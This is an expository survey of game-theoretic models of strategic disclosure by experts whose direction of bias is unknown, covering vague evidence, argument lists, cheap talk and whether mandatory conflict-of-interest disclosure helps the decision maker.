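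The two cases also differ in who publishes. At c = 1, a journalist with no stake publishes everything and those with the largest stakes publish least, so a more polarised press hides more. At c = 3, a journalist with no stake publishes nothing, because the audience would overreact to any news, and only those with large stakes are willing to publish big news, so a wider spread of opinions brings out more facts. Gao connects this to arguments about whether diverse values help or hurt public debate. In the model, the answer depends on how strongly the audience would react compared with how strongly the source thinks it should, which is hard to observe.

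Gao suggests media ownership as an application. Outlets that follow the facts would agree on the main headlines and differ in which small items they skip. Outlets that want their audience to hold a fixed belief would avoid big stories and choose among minor ones. The studies Gao cites find that coverage changes with ownership to match the new owner's agenda. These findings fit either pattern, so we can't tell from them which kind of outlet is common.

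An expert who always wants the strictest rule has no overreaction to fear, which is why the single-minded solvent experts show the biggest results in their favour even though they ignore the facts completely. An expert who always wants a rule of 0.6 does have to worry about overreaction. If silence gets her 0.5, she shows only results between 0.5 and 0.7, because a result of 0.9, for example, would take the rule further from 0.6 than silence does.

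An insensitive sender can make silence ambiguous even when the receiver knows exactly what the sender wants. Hummel and colleagues give an example in which the state lies between −50 and 50 and the sender has an even chance of being informed. Her ideal action moves 0.45 for each unit that the receiver's moves, and the two coincide when the state is about 0.34. In one equilibrium she discloses states from −2.58 to 29.54. In another, with the same preferences and odds, she discloses only those from −0.05 to 4.20. A receiver who hears nothing must consider that the state may be very high, very low or unknown to the sender.

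### When silence can still be made to unravel

All these failures occur because the receiver has no way to interpret silence that every sender would find no better than having the truth known. Researchers studying full disclosure had identified this cause before anyone worked out the hidden regions.

Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extend Milgrom's result to senders whose ideal action changes with the facts. They prove that full disclosure still occurs under much weaker conditions, which cover all the preferences that Crawford and Sobel allowed for cheap talk.

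Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, restates an earlier condition for full disclosure. If the sender can prove each state exactly, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if every set of states that a message could prove has a worst-case reading that no sender whose true state is in the set prefers to the truth. The condition also applies to the set of all states, because silence rules none of them out.

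The worst case is at one end of the scale when the sender is a known overstater, but with other biases it can lie in the middle. Seidmann and Winter's conditions also cover a bias that changes direction once, provided it does so in the right order. Mathis illustrates this with a doctor who examines a patient before surgery. Both want more surgery the worse the patient's condition is, but the doctor wants less than the patient does if the patient is fairly healthy, and more if the patient is very ill. A patient who hears nothing can assume the middling condition at which the two would agree. This assumption leads to more surgery than the truth would if the doctor has found the patient healthy, and to less if the doctor has found a serious illness. The doctor loses by staying silent in both cases, and so discloses.

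The solvent official may also read silence as a middling result, but in his case this has the opposite effect. The doctor's wishes are more extreme than the facts on both sides, so a middle reading punishes silence whatever the facts are. An overstater with a low result and an understater with a high one both want the official's estimate to move toward the middle, so the same reading rewards their silence. No other reading does better, because reading silence as low encourages understaters to stay silent and reading it as high encourages overstaters to do so. Better evidence would not help the official, since his expert can already prove the danger exactly.

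Giovannoni and Seidmann (2007) give a test that is easier to apply in *Secrecy, two-sided bias and the value of evidence*. They assume a finite number of sender types, each able to prove any true statement about her type, including that it is one of two particular types. As Mathis reports their result, full disclosure is then an equilibrium if and only if no two types would each strictly prefer to be mistaken for the other. The overstater who has found 0.4 and the understater who has found 0.6 would each strictly prefer to be mistaken for the other.

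According to Mezzetti, they also prove that an equilibrium with no disclosure exists if and only if every type of sender prefers the action an uninformed receiver would take to the one a fully informed receiver would take. An expert who wants a rule of 0.5 whatever the danger meets this condition. Experts with a fixed bias do not, since an overstater who has found a danger of 0.9, for example, would rather prove it than accept a rule of 0.5. When the receiver does not know the direction of these experts' bias, neither full disclosure nor complete secrecy is an equilibrium.

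Wolinsky (2003), in *Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain*, studied a sender whose bias can take only two values. She can underreport by showing only part of the evidence in favour of an action, but she cannot claim more than she has. In the equilibrium that Mezzetti describes, a biased sender whose favourable evidence exceeds some threshold shows all of it, while all other types choose at random between reports. A receiver who sees a modest amount of favourable evidence therefore can't tell whether the sender has held some back.

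## Vague but true evidence

For most of the last section, the expert could only disclose her report or withhold it. Suppose she can now disclose any range that contains the truth, as the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models could. Those sellers did not benefit from this option because the buyer knew which way they were biased. In *Manipulative Disclosure*, Mezzetti gives the same option to an expert whose direction of bias the official does not know, and the expert benefits greatly from it.

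### Two experts, one range

The two experts from the earlier example both want a rule of 0.6. One has a finding of 0.4 and a bias of +0.2, and the other has a finding of 0.8 and a bias of −0.2. Both can truthfully say that the danger is between 0.4 and 0.8. If nobody else would give this range, and the official thinks the two experts are equally likely, he expects a danger of 0.6 on average and sets the rule there. Each expert gets the rule she wanted, so neither has a reason to be more precise.

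The official knows that his rule is 0.2 away from the true danger, but he can't tell whether it is too strict or too lax, and any other rule would be worse on average.

Mezzetti calls such experts "twins". An expert with state θ and bias b has a twin with state θ + 2b and bias −b, and both disclose the range between the two states. The truth is always at one end of the range, and an official who knew the direction of the bias would know which end.

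In the simplest version of the model, the state can be any number at all, with no number more likely than another, and the bias is equally likely to be anything from −b_H to +b_H. No ordinary probability distribution spreads evenly over an endless scale, but the assumption is a convenient way to study the middle of a long scale without worrying about its ends. Every expert then has a twin who is exactly as likely as she is, so every expert gets her ideal rule. The official's rule is off by the full size of her bias. If biases run from −1 to 1, his average error is 0.5. (Errors in this section are plain distances between the rule and the danger, not squared ones.)

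In this balanced case the evidence is unnecessary. The expert could name the rule she wants and the official would set it, because the average danger among experts who want a rule of x is x. Mezzetti points out that plain talk could not produce the same outcome in the other versions of the model.

The main theorem holds for any smooth distribution in which every combination of state and bias is possible, even if the two are correlated. It does not require the endless scale or the even spread of biases. In every equilibrium, each state has a band of moderate biases around zero, and an expert whose bias falls inside the band gets exactly the rule she wants. An expert with a stronger bias gets the same rule as one at the edge of the band.

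Suppose the official always learned the truth when the danger was near 0.5. An expert could instead say "between 0.45 and 0.55", and the official would have to set a rule in that range, say 0.52. An expert who had found 0.5 and had an upward bias of 0.02 would then prefer the vague statement to reporting 0.5. If the official knew that the expert wanted to overstate the danger, he could respond by setting the rule at 0.45. But when experts may lean either way, any rule he sets in that range is the one some expert most wants.

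### When one direction is more likely

If biases are still evenly spread but run from −0.6 to 1, overstaters outnumber understaters, and the strongest overstaters have no counterpart with an equal and opposite bias. For example, no expert has a bias of −0.9 to match an expert with a bias of +0.9.

Mezzetti shows that experts then get their ideal rule up to a cutoff bias b\*, and that every expert above the cutoff moves the rule by b\* and no further. When overstaters are the more numerous side, the cutoff is

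b\* = b_H − √(b_H² − b_L²)

which here is 1 − √(1 − 0.36) = 0.2.

The formula comes from considering all the experts who end up with a rule of 6. They all say that the danger is between 5.8 and 6.6, but they fall into two groups. The first group wants a rule of 6. Their biases range from −0.6 to 0.2, and the dangers they have found range correspondingly from 6.6 down to 5.8. The second group has found a danger of exactly 5.8 and has biases above 0.2. These experts want a rule above 6, but to get it they would have to lie by reporting a range that starts above 5.8.

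The rule of 6 has to be the average danger in the two groups together, so the dangers above 6 and those below it must balance. The understaters contribute ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 above. Below, the overstaters up to the cutoff contribute ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, and those piled up at 5.8 contribute 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which also makes 0.18. In general the balance is

½b_L² = ½b\*² + b\*(b_H − b\*)

and solving it for b\* gives the formula.

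Biases from −0.6 to 0.2 cover half the range, so half the experts get exactly what they want. The official's average error is b_L² / (b_H − b_L), or 0.36/1.6 = 0.225. The experts miss their ideal rule by 0.2 on average, and only the strong overstaters miss it at all.

The official is still sceptical, but only partly. When he hears "5.8 to 6.6", he sets the rule a quarter of the way up that range. He would set it at the bottom if he knew that the expert was an overstater, and in the middle in the balanced case.

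All the understaters get their ideal action here, because there are plenty of overstaters for them to hide among. Mezzetti generalizes this result in a 2025 article in the RAND Journal of Economics, comparing the weighted mass of left-biased and right-biased experts who share the same ideal action. Experts on the side with less mass always get that action. Only some on the other side do, and the rest move the action part of the way toward it.

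### The value of looking neutral

In the next table, the spread of possible biases stays at 2 and the whole range moves upward, so the official becomes more confident that the expert overstates.

| Possible biases | Cutoff | Experts who get exactly what they want | Official's average error | Expert's average distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| −0.8 to 1.2 | 0.31 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
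| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.09 | 29% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 to 1.8 | 0.01 | 11% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | none | 0 | 1.00 |

The expert in the last row wants a rule that is too strict by 1 on average, and the official learns the exact truth from her. The expert in the first row has an average bias of zero but is the worst source in the table. Mezzetti concludes that decision makers should look for highly biased experts whose direction of bias they know, and that experts should try to look unbiased beforehand.

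An expert has reason to hide which way she is biased. Suppose her bias is +0.5. If the official thinks biases run from −1 to 1, she moves the rule by 0.5. If he thinks they run from −0.6 to 1, she moves it by 0.2, and if he is sure that she leans upward, she can't move it at all. Mezzetti says that experts should be "poker faced", and suggests that a firm of advisers could benefit from diversity partly because clients would find it harder to guess which way the firm leans.

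An adviser who looks neutral does harm when her bias could be large and the official doesn't know its direction. An adviser whose bias is somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1 also looks neutral, but the official loses only 0.05 on average with her.

More doubt also isn't always good for the expert. If the possible biases widen from −0.6 and 1 to −0.8 and 1.2, their average stays at 0.2 and the official's average error rises from 0.225 to 0.32. By Mezzetti's measure the expert is unaffected, because her average distance from her ideal stays at 0.2. But the model defines her preferences by squared losses, and her average squared loss rises slightly, from 0.107 to 0.119.

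Mezzetti's political example is Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, who in 2003 presented evidence to the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Bush administration could have sent Dick Cheney, the vice president, or Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, but people generally saw both as hawks. Powell had a reputation as a moderate, so the audience was less sure that he would select evidence to justify a war. By this account, that uncertainty gave him more "manipulative power" than Cheney or Rumsfeld had.

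Mezzetti offers this only as a suggestive example, and it fits the model loosely. The theorem applies only if members of the Council thought that Powell might want to understate the threat. If they were only unsure whether he was honest or hawkish, all the possible biases were zero or positive, and they should have read every vague claim at its weakest. The model also assumes that the evidence is genuine, but intelligence reports can be wrong. The example supports the idea that governments value a messenger whose bias the audience finds hard to judge. It is much less clear that Powell's audience was in the position of Mezzetti's official.

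### Where the manipulation runs out

When the scale has ends, an expert near one of them has less room to move the rule by being vague. If the danger again runs from 0 to 1, an expert who has found 0.9 and has a bias of +0.3 would need a twin who had found 1.5, which is impossible. An expert at the very end whose bias points off the scale gains nothing from vagueness. If the danger is 1 and she leans upward, she would like a rule above 1, but the official will never set one. The best she can get is 1, so she proves the danger is 1. The same goes for an understater who has found the solvent harmless. An overstater who has found it harmless can still use vagueness to pull the rule upward.

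In Mezzetti's model, a wider spread of possible states therefore helps the expert and hurts the official, because more experts are far from the ends. In practice, an official who knows little about solvents is easier to manipulate than one who can already rule out most values. He can protect himself by learning more about the subject, even if he learns nothing about the expert.

The argument also depends on there being only one expert. Mezzetti leaves open how that expert would change her disclosures if there were a second, whose bias might differ from hers.

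This result depends most on the expert being free to choose her range, because each range lets a different pair of experts compromise on the same rule. If the official accepts only precise figures, the expert must either show her report or stay silent, and the only compromise left is the rule he sets after silence. On a scale from 0 to 10, with biases evenly spread from −1 to 1, that rule can be 5. An expert then stays silent only if her result is within twice her bias of 5, below it if she wants a higher rule and above it if she wants a lower one. This happens 10% of the time, and the official's average error is about 0.07, compared with 0.5 when experts chose their ranges freely on a scale with no ends.

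Earlier work on precise disclosure found a different benefit. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) studies senders who are known to want to look as good as possible. For example, a college that ranks tenth calls itself a top-ten college. A careful reader assumes the lowest quality in the range, as Grossman's apple buyer did, but a naive reader assumes the midpoint. In the paper's model, a sender with quality 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 discloses "0.4 to 1". The careful reader guesses 0.4 and the naive one guesses 0.7.

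If senders must be precise or silent, the weaker ones stay silent and hope for a naive reader. Careful readers do slightly worse than when vague messages are allowed, because they can't tell the silent senders apart, while naive readers do better. Hagenbach and Koessler (2017), in *Simple versus rich language in disclosure games*, had found the same effects on both kinds of reader. Deversi and colleagues add that readers as a whole gain when precision is required. If half of them are naive, the average squared error falls from about 0.042 to 0.022.

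Their laboratory test gives this some support. The 158 participants each played 15 rounds as senders or receivers, with quality drawn from 0 to 5. Senders who could use ranges disclosed something 75% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those who had to be precise. Receivers' average mistakes did not differ significantly between the two groups overall, but they were about 0.16 points smaller when senders had to be precise in the rounds where the sender followed the predicted strategy. Because those rounds were picked out afterwards, this is weaker evidence than the raw comparison. Still, the overall difference also becomes marginally significant after dropping only the 12 rounds, out of 1,185, in which a sender with the highest quality disclosed nothing.

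Requiring precise evidence mainly protects naive readers if the direction of the sender's bias is known, but it also protects a perfectly rational official if the direction is unknown.

Mezzetti's expert knows the exact danger, so every range she gives is vague on purpose. A real expert's tests may only narrow the danger to between 0.4 and 0.8, and if the official then demands one number, she can pick the one she likes. He would do better to ask for the full range that the tests support, but he would need to know enough about the tests to recognise it.

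A sender may also stay vague when the receiver knows which way she is biased, if he would use the truth against her. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, give the example of a buyer who can prove what a good is worth to her before a monopolist sets a price. If she proves that it is worth exactly 60, he will charge 60 and she will gain nothing. Suppose values are evenly spread from 0 to 100. If every buyer with a value between 50 and 100 proves only that her value is in that range, the seller does best to charge 50, and every buyer with a value above 50 gains. The seller can treat any narrower proof as coming from the buyer with the highest value that fits it, and charge that value, so no buyer gains by being more exact. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, unlike in Mezzetti's model, alongside many vaguer ones.

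### Evidence that comes as a list of arguments

Much expert advice comes as a list of points for and against, rather than as a range on a single scale. Dziuda (2011) models this kind of advice in *Strategic argumentation*. The official has to choose between a strict rule and a lax one, and each study of the solvent is an argument for one of them. He wants to know what share of all the arguments favours the strict rule. The expert can prove each argument she gives, but not that she has given them all. She may be honest, and so list every argument, or she may be a persuader, who wants the same rule whatever the facts.

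Dziuda finds that persuaders include arguments against their own side. Suppose first that half of all experts are persuaders, and that all persuaders favour the strict rule. The expert has 50 arguments for the strict rule and between 0 and 50 against it, with each number equally likely.

If persuaders left out every opposing argument, a list of 50 to 0 would almost certainly come from a persuader. The official would put the strict rule's share at about 70%, allowing for arguments the expert might be hiding. A list of 50 to 1 could then come only from an honest expert, and it would raise the estimate to 98%. So persuaders would include one opposing argument, then two, until adding more stopped helping them.

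Dziuda's 2006 working paper of the same title concentrates on an equilibrium in which this process ends at a threshold, about 18 opposing arguments in the example. Any list with 50 arguments for the strict rule and up to 18 against it leads to the same estimate, about 74%. If there are 30 opposing arguments, an honest expert lists them all, which leads to an estimate of 62.5%, while a persuader lists at most 18, which leads to about 74%.

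The official therefore ignores the opposing arguments in a persuader's list. Fewer of them would suggest a stronger case if the expert is honest but more concealment if she is not, and persuaders choose their lists so that the two effects cancel. Conceding a few points against her own side does not show that an expert is neutral. She would have to concede more than a persuader would be willing to, which means more than 18 in the example.

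When persuaders may favour either rule, how much the official learns depends on the length of the list. Only an honest expert or a persuader for the strict rule would give many arguments for the strict rule, so the official knows which way to correct a list with many of them. He can assume she has held back no arguments for the strict rule, and he discounts the arguments for the other rule as before. Only an honest expert would give many arguments for both rules. But an honest expert or either kind of persuader might give a short list, and the official ignores it because he can't tell which side's arguments are missing.

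This result is more hopeful than Mezzetti's, because an expert with plenty of evidence reveals which way she might lean. The difference comes mostly from what the biased experts want. Dziuda's persuader for the strict rule always benefits if the official thinks the case for it is stronger, so she never holds back an argument in its favour. Mezzetti's overstater who wants a rule of 0.6 doesn't want the official to believe in a danger of 0.9, and an expert with the opposite bias also wants 0.6. An official can therefore learn a good deal from a long list of arguments if the advisers are single-minded advocates, but if their aims are moderate, more evidence may only give them more ways to be vague.

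The two models agree on other points. In Dziuda's working paper too, a persuader does better when the official thinks her kind is rare. For example, a financial adviser who secretly favours an unpopular stock persuades more investors than one who favours a popular stock. The official also does better when he knows the subject, at least when persuaders can favour only one side, because he has a better idea of how many arguments there should be. He may sometimes learn more from an expert who has read less, because she has fewer arguments to hide.

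## Unverifiable claims from a sender of unknown direction

An expert who lists arguments can prove each one, but often an expert gives only her word, which the official can't check. Ignoring her would usually be a mistake, even if he also doesn't know which way she leans.

Suppose the solvent is either dangerous or safe, and the official puts the chance of danger at 0.2 before he asks the expert. The expert knows the answer and says either "dangerous" or "safe". Honest experts (40%) tell the truth, overstaters (30%) always say "dangerous", and understaters (30%) always say "safe".

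If the solvent is dangerous, honest experts and overstaters both say so, and he hears "dangerous" 70% of the time. If it is safe, only overstaters say "dangerous", so he hears it 30% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of danger after that word:

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for "safe" gives 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. He still learns something from either word, even though 60% of experts ignore the facts.

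He also learns about the expert from what she says. Overstaters account for 0.30 of the 0.38 chance of hearing "dangerous", so a warning raises the chance that she is an overstater from 0.30 to 0.79. Hearing "safe" raises the chance that she is an understater only to 0.48. Danger was unlikely to begin with, so honest experts seldom warn of it, and most warnings come from overstaters, who would have given them anyway.

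The official should therefore conclude that the warning probably came from an overstater, but also that danger is almost twice as likely as he had thought. If the sender is an overstater, her warning carries no information and the chance of danger is still 0.2. If she is honest, the solvent is certainly dangerous. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.79 × 0.2 + 0.21 × 1, which is 0.37 again. An official who dismisses the warning because its source is probably biased ignores the 21% chance that she is honest.

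If all the biased experts were overstaters, "safe" would prove safety, because only an honest expert would say it. "Dangerous" would raise the chance of danger only to 0.29. Replacing half of the overstaters with understaters makes "dangerous" more credible and "safe" less so.

### Which figures the official can believe

Suppose the level of danger can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the expert can name a figure. Again, 40% of experts are honest, and the rest are evenly split between biases of +0.7 and −0.7. In the most informative equilibrium, the official accepts any figure between 0.40 and 0.60 as exact. He treats higher figures as 0.60 and lower ones as 0.40.

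All the overstaters name the top figure. So do honest experts who find a danger above 0.60, since no other figure would get them a stricter rule. The average danger in this group is 0.60, so the official is right to set the rule there. An honest expert who finds a danger of 0.9 gets the same rule as an overstater who finds the solvent harmless.

When experts with modest biases had test reports, they showed the extreme results and hid some of the middling ones. When claims can't be verified, the honest expert can convey her exact finding only if it is middling.

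If the official could rule out one direction of bias, claims at one end of the scale would become credible. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) find that an analyst can't fully reveal their information if investors have any doubt that the analyst's incentives match their own. They also find that coarse rating categories like those brokerages use arise as equilibria. Under certain conditions, an analyst with aligned incentives can credibly give bad news about a stock but never good news.

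In one example, half of analysts are honest and half have a bias of +0.6, so they want investors to value the stock well above its worth. An honest analyst who finds a value below 0.59 can report it exactly, because no biased analyst would want to say anything so low. Investors treat any higher claim as 0.59. Bad news is credible here because investors know nobody gains by inventing it. That reason no longer holds if some analysts might want the price to fall.

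### When each direction makes the other readable

The biased experts in these examples want to send the same message whatever they find. *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (Li, 2003) studies an expert whose preferred decision depends on the facts but whose direction of bias is unknown to the official. She can then communicate more effectively than if the official knew the direction.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the sender's bias is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. If the official knows which, he learns nothing from her claims, because 0.3 is above the limit of 0.25 for informative talk in Crawford and Sobel's standard example. He sets the rule at 0.5 whatever she says, and his average squared error is 0.083.

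If the receiver doesn't know which way the expert is biased, two messages can be credible. The expert says "high" if she wants a rule above 0.5 and "low" if she wants one below it.

- An overstater says "high" when the danger is above 0.2. This happens 80% of the time, and the average danger is then 0.6.
- An understater says "high" only when the danger is above 0.8. This happens 20% of the time, and the average danger is then 0.9.

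The average danger behind "high" is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, and by symmetry the average behind "low" is 0.34. The official sets the rule at 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low". Since 0.5 is halfway between these rules, each expert chooses the one closer to her ideal. The official's average squared error falls to 0.058.

The words "low" and "high" stay informative because the official doesn't know which way the sender is biased. An overstater who has found a danger of 0.1 and wants a rule of 0.4 says "low", because that brings a rule of 0.34, while "high" brings 0.66. If the official knew that she was an overstater, he would take "low" to mean a danger between 0 and 0.2 and set the rule at 0.1. She would then prefer to say "high", which would bring a rule of 0.6, and the words would stop being informative. When he doesn't know, he has to allow for understaters, who say "low"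 even at a danger of 0.7. This keeps the rule after "low" high enough that overstaters are still willing to say it. Similarly, the possibility of overstaters keeps the rule after "high" low enough that understaters are willing to say "high".

The expert gains as well. Her own average squared loss is 0.173 if the official knows her direction and 0.090 if he doesn't.

With three words instead of two, the rules become 0.31, 0.50 and 0.69, and the official's error falls to 0.055. When the biases are exactly balanced, they can use any number of words, but the error never falls below 0.054. In the middle of the scale, as in Mezzetti's balanced case, the expert wants the rule that is best for the official, so she has no reason to distort her message.

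Every equilibrium in Li's model divides the scale into intervals, as in Crawford and Sobel, but here the official learns which interval contains the rule the expert wants.

Li also finds that the official does better when the two directions are more evenly balanced and when the bias is smaller. If 90% of experts are overstaters and the biases are still 0.3 in either direction, the two words lead to rules of 0.19 and 0.55, and the error is 0.069. With 99% overstaters the error is about 0.081, so almost all of the benefit is gone. A small doubt about direction therefore does little to make unverifiable claims informative, although it had a large effect on silence when the expert had evidence.

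### Making the sender reveal her bias

Many laws and professional rules require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. The American Physician Payments Sunshine Act, for example, covers doctors' financial interests in makers of drugs and medical devices. The usual argument is that a client who knows about the conflict can allow for it.

In the example with biases of 0.3, such a rule would raise the official's error from 0.058 to 0.083. He would learn exactly how to correct the expert's statements, but those statements would no longer contain any useful information.

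Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare mandatory disclosure of an expert's bias with a regime in which the expert can reveal it only through talk. They find that nondisclosure can raise welfare for both parties "in many scenarios". The more biased kind of expert communicates more precisely when the bias is hidden, and the less biased kind may too if the two kinds lean in different directions.

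Later papers differ in how strongly they state this result. Mezzetti describes it as a proof that, when the direction is uncertain, revealing the bias always reduces the information conveyed and the welfare of both parties. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, say only that the decision maker may prefer not to know the bias if his losses grow steeply enough with his errors. According to *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), disclosure need not improve communication.

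The claim always holds only if the biases are restricted. Suppose the bias is either +0.05 or −1, with equal probability. If the official learns which bias the sender has, his average squared error is 0.016 with the mild overstater and 0.083 with the extreme understater, or 0.050 overall.

When the direction is hidden, the understater always uses the word that leads to the laxest rule, r. The official learns nothing about the danger from her choice, so his average error with her is 0.083 + (r − 0.5)². The mild overstater can't get a rule below r either. When she finds a danger below r, the rule is too strict by at least the difference, which adds at least r³/3 to the official's average error with her. His overall average error is therefore at least 0.057, even when r is about 0.41, the value that minimises the total. Disclosure would therefore help him. Without it, the understater's constant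 use of the laxest word makes that word nearly useless to the mild overstater, who could otherwise report low dangers quite well.

Li also says, without qualification, that disclosing the bias never benefits either party. This example shows that the claim doesn't hold for every pair of opposite biases. It does hold in the uniform example when the biases are equal and opposite. Hiding the direction then helps at every bias size below 0.5, and above that size talk conveys nothing whether or not the direction is disclosed.

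Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Take the stock analysts again, who are equally likely to have a bias of 0 or +0.6:

| What investors and the analyst know about the bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows that it is 0.3, the average of the two | 0.083 |
| It is 0 or 0.6, and only the analyst knows which | 0.057 |
| It is 0 or 0.6, and everyone knows which | 0.042 |

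Mezzetti credits Morgan and Stocken with showing that uncertainty about the bias may help compared with a known intermediate bias, which is the change from the first row to the second. Revealing the actual bias would still help here, as the third row shows.

The second row also requires the analyst to know her own bias. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) considers the case where nobody has private information about the bias, so communication depends on the conflict that both sides expect after a public report. If the analyst doesn't know whether her bias will turn out to be 0 or 0.6, she behaves as if it were 0.3, and investors learn nothing. A public report that revealed her bias before she spoke would cut the error to 0.042. But if the solvent expert doesn't yet know which company will hire her, and her bias is equally likely to become +0.3 or −0.3, she behaves as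 if she had no bias and tells the official everything. In that case, a public report revealing her bias would reduce what the official learns.

When only the size of the bias is uncertain, the case for hiding it is weaker. *Advice from an Expert with Unknown Motives* (Dimitrakas and Sarafidis, 2005) found, in Mezzetti's summary, that revealing the bias may reduce the information conveyed. But if the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, revealing it reduces the error from about 0.060 to about 0.057. Hiding the bias lets the more biased expert communicate slightly better, because she can sometimes report a very low danger, but in this example that gain is smaller than the loss from the less biased expert communicating worse.

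### The same rule when the sender has evidence

The comparison reverses when the expert has evidence. For each bias size, the next table assumes equal and opposite biases and a uniformly distributed state. The talk columns give the official's error in the most informative equilibrium. The evidence columns assume that the expert always has a test report, which she either shows or withholds. If she withholds it and the official doesn't know the direction of her bias, he sets a rule of 0.5.

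| Size of bias | Talk, direction known | Talk, direction hidden | Evidence, direction known | Evidence, direction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.042 |

Making the expert reveal which way she is biased raises the error in every row but the last when her claims are unverifiable, and makes no difference in the last row. If she can present evidence, it eliminates the error.

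The two halves of the table have the same dangers, biases and losses. They differ only in whether the sender can send a false message.

An expert can answer the official's scepticism only if she has evidence. Suppose he learns that she overstates, and so sets a lower rule when she proves nothing. If she has found a danger of 0.8 and has a report, she shows it. If she has only words, anything she adds could also come from an overstater who has found 0.2. Hiding the direction of her bias makes the official less sceptical in both cases. If she has evidence, she then feels less pressure to show it. If she has only words, she can say "low" without bringing the rule down too far, so she is willing to say it when it is true.

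When a sender can lie but faces a penalty for it, as in *Truth and Deception*, a report changes the receiver's beliefs less if the receiver is more uncertain about what the sender gains from distorting it. A larger penalty doesn't clearly help, because it makes reports depend less on the sender's unknown motive but more on the noise in her language.

### When the expert may have no evidence

When the expert can show evidence, the case for compulsory disclosure also depends on the official knowing that she has a report. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, by Ming Li and Ting Liu, drops that assumption. The expert has a bias of +b or −b, where b is at most 0.25, and has run tests with probability q. If she has run them, she can show the result or say nothing. If she has not, she must say nothing.

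Suppose q is 0.8, the two directions are equally likely and b is 0.15. If the official doesn't know the direction, he sets a rule of 0.5 after silence. Overstaters with a report hide results between 0.2 and 0.5, and understaters hide results between 0.5 and 0.8.

If he knows that she is an overstater, he sets a rule of 0.32 after silence, and she hides results between 0.02 and 0.32. The hidden range has moved but is as long as before, so he gains nothing when she has run tests. When she hasn't run any, the best rule is 0.5, and his is now 0.18 too low. This raises his average squared error from 0.024 to 0.030.

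With a bias of 0.25, disclosing the expert's direction of bias reduces the receiver's error from 0.050 to 0.032. If he doesn't know her direction, an overstater with a report hides every result below 0.5. If he knows it, the rule he sets after silence falls to 0.31, and she can hide only results below that. He still sets the wrong rule for experts who have run no tests, but he learns enough from the others to make up for it.

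Li and Liu give the size of bias at which disclosure starts to help. With equally likely directions and a uniform state, it is

( (1 − q)(3 + √(1 − q)) / (32(1 + √(1 − q))³) )^(1/3)

| Chance that the expert has run tests | Disclosing the bias helps if its size is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

Compulsory disclosure therefore makes most sense for experts who almost certainly have evidence, or who have a lot to gain from hiding it. For a mildly biased adviser who may well know nothing, it mostly makes the official suspicious of honest silence. The harm is larger when the two possible directions of her bias are closer to equally likely, because the official then has more to learn about which way she is biased and reacts more strongly when he learns it.

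Disclosing an expert's bias can hurt even if all the possible biases point the same way, provided they are small. If the expert certainly has evidence, an official who knows the direction of her bias loses nothing by not knowing its size. But if she may have no evidence, learning the size makes the rule he sets after her silence vary from one expert to another, although it should be the same for every expert who has run no tests. Because losses are squared, this variation raises the expected loss.

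Li and Madarász give a different reason for hiding a bias. Their expert is always informed, and disclosing her bias hurts because her words lose their meaning. Li and Liu's expert can't lie, and disclosure hurts because the official reads too much into silence from experts who have no evidence to show. A regulator considering a disclosure rule would need to know which situation an industry is in. If advisers mostly give opinions that nobody can check, and could lean either way by similar amounts, the rule may stop them from saying anything useful. If they hold test results that they could publish, the same rule may lead them to do so.

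Compulsory disclosure may also be harder to enforce than the models assume. Bhattacharjee and colleagues object that a sender's bias is private information, so it is hard to see how anyone could make her disclose it truthfully. A law can require the solvent expert to say who pays her, but it can't easily establish how much the fee matters to her or whether other motives pull her the opposite way. She has little reason to volunteer the information either. In Li and Liu's model, an expert who could choose before learning the state would hide her bias, whichever way it ran.

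## Can a sender show that its bias runs the other way?

Some experts would like the official to know which way they lean. Suppose an expert has found the solvent dangerous and says so, and the official suspects that the ventilation company pays her, when in fact the solvent's maker does. If he knew that, he would take her warning more seriously, because she has no reason to raise a false alarm.

She can show him a test report if she has one, but if she has only her word, she has to convince him about her bias before she can convince him about the solvent.

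### Saying so

The easiest way for an expert to show which way she is biased is to tell the official. In the two-word model, 40% of experts are honest, 30% always say "dangerous", and 30% always say "safe", and the official initially puts the chance of danger at 0.2. Suppose the expert can also say, without penalty, who pays her.

If he took these declarations at face value, every overstater would say that the solvent's maker pays her, because that would make her warning conclusive. Every understater would say that she works for the ventilation company, to make her reassurance conclusive. So he can't take them at face value, and interpreting them differently doesn't help. However he interprets them, each combination of declaration and verdict leaves him with some belief about the danger. Overstaters choose the combination that makes that belief highest, as do honest experts who have found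 danger, since they want him to act on it. Understaters choose the combination that makes it lowest, as do honest experts who have found the solvent safe. He ends up at 0.37 or 0.10, the same as when nobody declared anything.

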